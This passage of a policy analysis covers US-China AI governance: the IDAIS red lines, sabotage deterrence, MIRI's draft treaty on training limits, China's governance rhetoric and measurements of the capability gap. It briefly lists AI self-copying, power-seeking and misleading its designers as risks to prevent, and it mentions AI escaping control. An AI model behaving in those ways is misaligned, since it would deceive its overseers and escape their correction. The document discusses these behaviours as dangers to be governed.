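- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
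- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to give access to world markets only to countries whose rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe. Later that year, in Venice, the group added incident reporting and contingency plans to its proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

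Two governments could sign these lines and still disagree about what they mean. "Unduly" and "substantially" would need definitions, and the rule on self-improvement allows almost anything a person approves. The cyber line is also out of date, since by April 2026 the same series of dialogues was warning that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser.

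That warning comes from the London statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). It is narrower than the Beijing text and probably more useful to negotiators, because it concentrates on criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, a threat neither government has to blame on the other. The signatories say the United States and China in particular should coordinate. They also want governments and developers to agree on levels of AI hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Like other Track 2 papers, neither text commits a government.

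### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect threats rather than promises to restrain rivals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the very abilities it would forbid. If one country seemed close to an AI that would give it lasting dominance, or that it might fail to control, they expect its rivals would sabotage the project first. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

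Their ladder of escalation starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the data or code in a training run. It continues with open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then missiles, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. In the simple game, sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone. With a 15% risk of disaster, a one-in-eight chance that a rival would wipe out the gain is enough to make mutual caution more attractive. This calculation excludes any war the sabotage might start.

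The scheme's inventors think it needs some agreements between rivals. They want each side to make the escalation ladder clear to the other, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that neither bombs a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They also want formal understandings against fortifying data centres. Their model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

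*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing but finds serious faults in it. Deterrence would probably slow AI down rather than stop it permanently, and it risks military escalation. If developers made their projects resistant to hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

A government would also struggle to know when to act. Mutual assured destruction deterred a nuclear attack, which would have been obvious. A training run that is about to produce a dominant AI may look like any other, so a government would have to strike without being sure. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Beijing could reasonably conclude that such threats are often empty, and Washington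 could reasonably conclude that carrying them out is very risky.

### A treaty limiting training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built with present methods, has published the most ambitious proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it through a two-member executive council, which could later admit others.

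The draft would limit how much computation goes into training a model, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many organizations besides the giant laboratories. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow.

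Limits on computation alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run at the lower threshold would match what a run at the upper one can do now. They therefore also propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence, and checking compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. Violations would lead to sanctions. If those failed, member states could disrupt the project by other means, which would again make a form of sabotage the last resort.

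Of the four families of proposals, only this one specifies in detail who is bound, what they must do, and who checks, but it is also the furthest from anything either government has offered. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create powers that a government could abuse. The halt might last for decades. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the danger of racing very high, and a reader who puts it at 1% will probably find the tradeoff absurd. They also concede that the political will is missing, so they offer a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building, which is close to the warnings and exchanges already under discussion.

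### The Cold War comparison

Supporters of all four approaches appeal to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite fearing each other more than Washington and Beijing do now. They agreed most easily on preventing accidents. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 on rules to keep their warships from colliding. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

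Verification came more slowly. The two countries signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but it came into force only in 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could verify it. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which scientists from each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, helped. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let members fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Agreeing in advance on how much each side can see is a good model for inspections that must protect commercial secrets. Such arrangements can also end through withdrawal, as when the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left a year later.

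The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest on binding limits. Governments owned the warheads and did not sell them, whereas private companies own the most capable AI models and profit from improving them. Both superpowers also knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control does not suit AI at this stage. China Daily reported that he thought the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data for such talks, and that he preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. The test treaty came only after sixteen years, while a limit on today's AI models could be out of date in one or two.

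In one respect, AI favours agreement more than missiles did, because an AI system that escapes control threatens its developer first, whereas a missile in its silo posed little danger to the country that owned it. If a second country racing adds to the risk of disaster, and disaster would be far worse than losing the race, a government may do better to hold back even when its rival does not.

The Cold War also had only two superpowers, whereas the AI race may include companies and smaller states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this, although it models the race as a contest between two equal players. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Washington and Beijing would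 need the consent of countries outside their agreement to make a pause last longer.

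## China's case for a just and equitable system of global AI governance

The Chinese government addresses its main argument about AI to countries that build neither the best models nor the best chips. Xi Jinping made this argument at length in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He said that AI came from humanity's collective wisdom and warned against "creating new historical injustice" by leaving poorer countries behind. Most of his points were already in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), though he said more about risk.

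### The argument as Chinese officials make it

Chinese officials start from the claim that AI is the common wealth of humanity. Xi credited seventy years of work by scientists around the world, and a supporter could add that models learn from text and pictures that people everywhere produced. Calling AI common "wealth" (财富) is a moral claim and doesn't change who owns it. By contrast, the law of the sea makes the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, so an international authority controls mining there and is supposed to share out the benefits. Neither Xi nor the Initiative proposes anything similar for Chinese companies' models.

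China presents AI as common wealth to which every country has a claim. The Initiative supports "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, extends this to making the rules. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026), Sun asked for equal participation, decision-making and benefits, and warned against a "law of the jungle" in which a few countries and companies monopolise AI resources. Jiang Tianjiao (2026), a scholar at Fudan University, likewise calls AI a public resource and wants more open-source software. A Chinese essay translated by the newsletter Sinocism criticises "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce goods to keep from others, and recommends "water-flow thinking" instead.

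Sun called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance because no other body is as universal or representative. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so developing countries have a large majority there. China also uses other channels. On 28 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and also asked for a central UN role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

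Countries with few engineers and no data centres can do little with equal rights alone, so officials also promise to help them build capacity. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If divided evenly among about 130 developing countries, the training places would come to roughly eight a year for each. That could help a ministry write rules or buy AI systems sensibly, but it wouldn't create an AI industry.

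The Initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

Keeping AI under human control can conflict with giving all countries equal rights to develop it. If the most powerful systems could escape control, they would be easier to monitor in a few places than in many, and a cap on training would stop countries that started late from catching up. A Chinese official could reply that the Initiative asks for "equal rules" as well as equal rights. That would be a good answer if the rules bound the leading countries, including China, as tightly as the others.

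### Where the phrases come from

Chinese diplomats use a small stock of phrases, most of them older than the present dispute over AI.

| Phrase | Literal sense | Usual English | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 公正合理 | Impartial and reasonable | "Just and equitable", "fair and equitable" | Institutions that Western countries dominate |
| 小圈子 | Small circle | "Exclusive groups", "small circles" | Coalitions led by the United States |
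| 智能向善 | Intelligence turned towards good | "AI for good" | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states |
| 以人为本 | People as the root | "People-centered", "human-centric" | Technology that harms people or escapes their control |

The ideas behind the first two go back at least to Deng Xiaoping. In *A New International Order Should Be Established*, Deng (1988) told India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, that "hegemonism, bloc politics and treaty organizations no longer work". He wanted a new economic order, as he had at the UN in 1974, and a new political order based on the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence. China and India had agreed on these in 1954: respect for sovereignty and territory, non-aggression, non-interference, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The fourth reappears in the 2023 Initiative as "mutual respect, equality, and mutual benefit".

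*Promoting the Democratisation of International Relations*, a Chinese survey of sixty years of Party thinking, describes opposition to hegemony as the most important part of that tradition. "Democratisation" in this literature refers to equality between states rather than elections within them.

The phrase 公正合理 became standard in the 1990s, when Party documents under Jiang Zemin called for a just and reasonable *new* international order. By 2007 Hu Jintao was asking for the existing order to become *more* just and reasonable. China had joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and was doing well under the old rules, so it had less reason to replace them. On AI, Xi speaks of building a system, probably because there isn't much of an existing system to reform.

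Zhu and Cimek (2016), in *China and New International Order*, translate the Chinese phrase as "fair and reasonable", which is closer to the original than "just and equitable". "Equitable" suggests sharing things out, while "reasonable" could also describe an arrangement that gives a powerful country its due.

That second sense is easy to find in Chinese scholarship. *The "Justice Deficit" of the International Order* (2023), by You Qiming of China's National University of Defense Technology, distinguishes fair outcomes from fair procedures. It finds unfair outcomes both between rich and poor countries and between rising and established powers. For example, it argues that China's share of votes in the International Monetary Fund is too small for the world's second-largest economy. This implies that bigger economies deserve more votes, whereas the Initiative calls for equal rights regardless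 of a country's size. A government that asks only for 公正合理 ("just and equitable") governance doesn't have to choose between these principles. You Qiming also concedes that wider representation can make agreement harder to reach. That is a problem for proposals to have all 193 UN members write the rules for AI, because the technology changes every few months.

小圈子 ("small circle") is a rude term for a clique. It is You's term for the security groups he says the United States is building to squeeze China. The ministry applied it to AI in November 2026, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Bloomberg's reporter described the declaration's purpose as guarding against "Chinese influence", according to Beijing Daily (2026). Asked about it on 16 November, days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning,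 replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive small circles (China News Service, 2026). She didn't name the United States, and on the summit she said only that the two sides were in touch. By using the phrase, she could object to the declaration without putting the meeting at risk.

Officials often pair this complaint with one about "overstretching" national security, their usual description of American technology controls. Guo made both complaints together in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, according to Global Times.

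The two gentler phrases are harder to translate. "AI for good" is also the name of a UN agency's annual summit, so it sounds familiar abroad. Xi's version in Shanghai was 向上向善, "for the positive and for good". The same four characters appear in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which encourage "positive" content and require services to uphold core socialist values. A Chinese company may therefore hear a political instruction in the phrase as well as the promise about safety that a foreign listener hears.

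以人为本 ("people-centered") was a slogan of Hu Jintao's government, and its English translation resembles the "human-centric" AI of the Bletchley Declaration. Western governments usually use "human-centric" to mean that AI should respect individual rights. The Initiative also mentions people's rights, but alongside the wellbeing of humanity and the security of society, which give a government more room to restrict individuals.

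Chinese also uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security, so a sentence about "AI 安全" can refer to a runaway model, a hacked network or a threat to the Party. Some official translations also shift the emphasis. Speaking in Chinese in Shanghai, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and 安全. In the official English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which makes safety sound more like the priority. The Chinese text also calls for putting the UN's important role into effect, while the English only calls on countries to "recognize" it.

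### Why other governments like it

Developing countries complained about the concentration of AI without prompting from China. In September 2024 Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly that AI was creating an oligopoly of knowledge, run by a few companies based in even fewer countries. He asked for a system of intergovernmental rules in which every state had a seat. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that governance must include access for the Global South, which lacked computing power, talent, data and money. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India, South Africa and Ethiopia as well as China, called for global AI governance with the UN at its core.

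China has worked to turn this agreement into support for its own projects. It co-hosted a meeting on AI capacity with Zambia at the UN in September 2024, according to *MFA Regular Press Conference* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the 29 original signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In November, Xinhua reported 38 founding members.

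In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says China's offer is more attractive than most of its earlier attempts to found technology bodies because many governments cannot afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules that others wrote. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina adds that officials in Washington may dismiss Xi's lines about cultural diversity, but that most of the world has no frontier laboratory and has reason to listen. The emphasis on sovereignty also attracts governments that want protection from foreign disinformation, as well as those that want no foreign comment on how they censor their own citizens.

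Countries can share the complaint without following China. India, for example, is China's rival and would hardly accept its leadership. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, published a count of nearly 160 countries and international organisations that support Xi's broader Global Governance Initiative, about four times as many as have joined WAICO. Countries can praise a general initiative without committing to anything, so WAICO's membership is the better measure of support for China on AI. Schaefer said in July that she wanted to see a broader range of members before she believed the organisation was gaining ground. The nine additional members are a modest gain.

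Some critics also accuse China of blocking other developing countries from the path it took. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning denied that China was "pulling up the ladder" on them (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). She was responding to a question from Xinhua, the state news agency, which suggests that the ministry wanted a chance to answer.

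### What China might want from it

Foreign and Chinese writers explain the position in four ways, and more than one explanation can be true. The explanations lead to different expectations about what China will do.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements about AI's dangers and treats them as grounds for hope. MIRI produced the draft treaty on training limits, so it has been looking for such signals. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks that Chinese leaders saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and that they talk about it more now that the gap is closing. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified Xi's speech as his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. He had raised a similar alarm about future technologies at a Politburo study session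 in January. Such sessions are better evidence of leaders' views than what they tell foreigners, but outsiders see only summaries of them.

Arcesati doubts that Xi means quite the same thing by "control" as Western safety researchers do, since in Chinese policy the word can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology. If China's concerns about risk and exclusion are real, we should expect its regulators to delay or withhold dangerous Chinese models even when the danger isn't political and no foreigner is watching, and its government to help countries that can buy little and offer little in return.

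**Influence over standards and markets.** Schaefer sees WAICO as a way for China to compete with the United States over governance and to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. You writes that China should judge reforms of the international order by whether they help its own development. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that in November 2023, soon after the Initiative's release, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration proposed that China's cybersecurity standards committee use it as a guide for writing standards. The committee is domestic, so the proposal doesn't show that China was exporting its standards.

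If this explanation is right, China's training courses and centres will steer governments towards Chinese products, and China will put more effort into bodies it hosts than into the UN. China has founded an organisation in Shanghai while calling the UN the main channel, which fits the second prediction, though one case doesn't prove it.

China's call to respect national differences may serve to shield its domestic practices from criticism. The Initiative asks for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and Costigan notes that a newer Chinese text on AI agents has a section on respecting diverse governance models. If the main purpose is to deflect criticism, we would expect China to resist outside scrutiny of censorship and surveillance even when that scrutiny would not reduce Chinese companies' sales. Costigan tests the promise of respect against the case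 of Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

But the Initiative also rejects the illegal collection of personal data and bias based on ethnicity or belief. Critics of Chinese policing in Xinjiang could quote both passages. A government that wanted only to protect itself would have left them out, unless it was sure nobody could enforce them.

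The Initiative may be a response to US chip controls. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) records that Xi launched it on 18 October 2023. Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before. Such a text takes longer than a day to draft, but the first broad controls were already a year old, and the passage on supply chains and coercive measures describes them closely. This explanation fits that passage better than the rest of the text, since Deng was already attacking bloc politics 35 years earlier. If it is right, China's complaints should fade when Washington loosens its rules or when Chinese chips are good enough, regardless of what happens to poorer countries.

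Influence and resentment of exclusion explain most of the record so far, and concern about catastrophic risk is the hardest motive to confirm. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open-weight models, and a decision on this could help distinguish the motives. If China is worried about danger, the restrictions should cover Chinese users as well as foreign ones. A government seeking influence would keep supplying its partners, and one retaliating for chip controls would cut off Americans first. In July Arcesati couldn't tell whether the restrictions were being discussed out of worry about unsafe models or fear of leaking Chinese know-how. The second motive would be hard to reconcile with the government's description of AI as the common wealth of humanity.

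## Whether the two countries are racing, and toward what

Describing the United States and China as racing implies that they are close competitors, that they have the same goal, and that each speeds up because of the other. Any of these claims can be true without the others. The two countries could be equally advanced while pursuing different goals, and companies could compete to build the same product whatever their governments want. The third claim matters most for an agreement, because a pact between governments would do little to slow development if each country's pace came mainly from domestic pressures.

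### How far apart the models are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and counts how many months earlier an American model had reached the level of the best Chinese one. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, runs its own tests and keeps some unpublished so that developers cannot train on the questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company, explains how the centre combines the results. CAISI estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, as the designers of some school exams do. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time.

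The technology news site The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has compared open-weight models with closed ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expresses the gap between the two countries as a percentage difference in scores.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
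| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, in The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Best Chinese and American models, after a September 2026 release | About 3%, down from 9% in May |

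The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the open-weight comparisons are a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

The gap between the same two models can be described as 3% or as six months, because strong models get similar scores on tests that have become easy. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 96% on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. On an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in a different programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. Averaging many of the easier tests would therefore suggest that China had nearly caught up. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished software test.

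Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because when progress speeds up, a follower can fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. The most likely explanation is that the leading models had started improving faster.

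CAISI is not neutral. The Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the centre describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. But its figures are close to the British ones, and Chinese experts quoted in China Daily also see weaknesses in Chinese AI. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, named demanding reasoning, the use of software tools and original innovation as weak points. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University was more optimistic and estimated the gap at two to three months.

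The case that China has caught up rests mainly on Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports a comparison in which K3 beat both models at building the visible parts of websites. Moonshot published its own results on 35 tests, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 and ahead of Fable 5 on 12. The newsletter Interconnects more cautiously guessed that the gap had shrunk to three to five months.

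UK AISI and CAISI then gave K3 harder tests, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one, the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it is dangerous in its own right. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the program through about 20 of them, while K3 never did. K3 is nearly level with the best American models at web design but far behind at breaking into computers, which is the ability that worries governments most.

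All these figures describe models that outsiders could test. Companies also keep stronger models to themselves for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models could be wider or narrower than the published one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap might grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

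### Compute and money

The two countries are much less evenly matched in the computing power needed to build the models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

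Estimates of China's compute are uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) count only verified Chinese systems and treat the total as a lower bound. Smugglers may have brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, but Epoch AI's range for that figure is 290,000 to 1.6 million. China would still have far less compute than the United States even if these estimates were off by a large margin.

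Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This 23-to-1 ratio exaggerates the difference because private investment excludes state money and what companies spend out of their own profits. Alibaba, for example, said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. But there is a large gap in sales too. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

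China can stay within about six months of the United States with a tenth of the compute because copying takes fewer resources than discovering. Chinese laboratories can read published research, see from American products what is possible, and design their models to need less computation. Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported. If Chinese developers do learn partly from American models, an American company that speeds up also helps them advance, so it cannot pull away simply by going faster.

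The two countries' released models are close in quality, but when Epoch AI made its count, every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. The compute gap matters more to a government or company that wants to run a good model a million times, for instance to automate research, than to one that wants to show it has such a model.

### What each side is trying to build

Trump has said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, but he uses the phrase as a new name for AI in general. His remark therefore doesn't show that he wants to build superintelligence in the usual sense, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.

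American companies literally intend to build superintelligence. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", and Meta set up a division called Superintelligence Labs that summer. A congressional commission on China recommended in November 2024 that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

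In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which his administration has compared to the Manhattan Project. Its task is more modest, to apply AI to scientific research with federal data and supercomputers. The Action Plan likewise predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards, and it criticises American organisations for being slow to adopt the technology.

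China's main AI plan, "AI Plus", is almost entirely about adoption. The State Council, the country's cabinet, published it in August 2025, and it covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for more than 70% of the economy and society to be using smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't specify how officials should measure use, so a phone with an AI assistant might count even if nobody uses the assistant. By 2035 China is supposed to have become an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society", but the plan sets no target for AGI or superintelligence.

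The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, takes the same direction. The Party recommendations that preceded it, in October 2025, called for AI Plus across the whole economy. They also called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, which is competitive language about using AI.

Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing it, and the following month the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. But the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that already existed, so the Politburo may have meant chatbots.

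Chinese laboratories are less ambiguous about their goals. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors that the company remained committed to AGI, a source told the South China Morning Post. Its managers have said that research will come before short-term revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Momentum Works published parts of a supposed transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors. The transcript covers a technical route to AGI and the shortage of compute, but nobody has authenticated it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, judged from the leaked minutes that Liang was unusual among Chinese technology leaders, so his views may not represent theirs.

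DeepSeek's backers include a national AI investment fund, so the Chinese state now owns part of a company that is openly trying to build AGI. The fund could have invested for ordinary industrial reasons. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan invested, and the arrangement keeps him in charge.

Laboratories in the two countries therefore resemble each other more than their governments do. Differences in the companies' methods are weak evidence that their goals differ, though observers sometimes draw that inference. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (Bloomberg Intelligence, 2026) contrasts American companies that push performance as far as it will go with Chinese ones that pursue efficiency. But a company that wanted superintelligence and couldn't get enough chips would also pursue efficiency.

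### Decisions that cite the other side

A particular decision is good evidence of a race if politicians made it because of their rival and probably would not have made it otherwise. Their statements about the rival are weaker evidence, because politicians in both countries mention the other so often.

Military programmes pass this test most easily. In August 2023 the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years. She said the purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. According to press reports, the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its makers intend. In its 2019 defence white paper,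 China accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority through new technology and said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon.

China's drive to make its own chips is the clearest civilian case, because American export controls gave it much of its urgency. The October 2025 recommendations call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and a few other technologies. It is less clear that China's first national AI strategy, published in 2017, was a response to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had beaten the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", and they surely caught officials' attention, but China was already planning to move into advanced industries.

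The Trump administration openly cites China as a reason to deregulate AI. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws said that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. But his administration has also cut rules in many industries that face no threat from a foreign rival, and AI companies had their own reasons for wanting less regulation. OpenAI, for example, cited China in a March 2025 submission to the White House when it asked for protection from state laws and for the right to train on copyrighted works.

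The evidence is thinnest on release dates. When DeepSeek's R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini within days, but Altman had said before R1 appeared that the model was about two weeks away. His account of a later decision is more convincing. After OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, he told CNBC that the prospect of a world built mostly on Chinese open models had been a factor, though not the only one. Chinese competition seems to have changed what OpenAI released, but this doesn't show that it led OpenAI to cut safety work.

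Competition among American companies explains much of the haste that people attribute to competition with China. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI announced the model in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 did well, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

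The same goes for spending. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they answer to shareholders. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, said in 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk for Google than investing too much. He was thinking of customers and competitors. Chinese companies also compete with one another. Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday in 2025, when attention was on DeepSeek. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers and three American "frontier champions", so domestic pressure may be even greater in China.

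China may be less a reason for American companies to speed up than a reason for Washington not to slow them down. If Vance's worry about a one-sided pause were no longer persuasive, the companies would still be racing one another, but a government that wanted to intervene would face one fewer objection.

### The sceptics' case

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the idea of a race in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans who assume one exists may create it. If officials in Washington believe in the race, they will cut corners, restrict trade and refuse to talk. Chinese officials will then see a country seeking lasting dominance over theirs and may conclude that they have to compete.

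He and Stephen Cave had made part of this argument in 2018, when they distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of merely talking about one. Talk alone can weaken support for safety work and make careful people look naive or disloyal. It also helps those who ask for subsidies or lighter rules.

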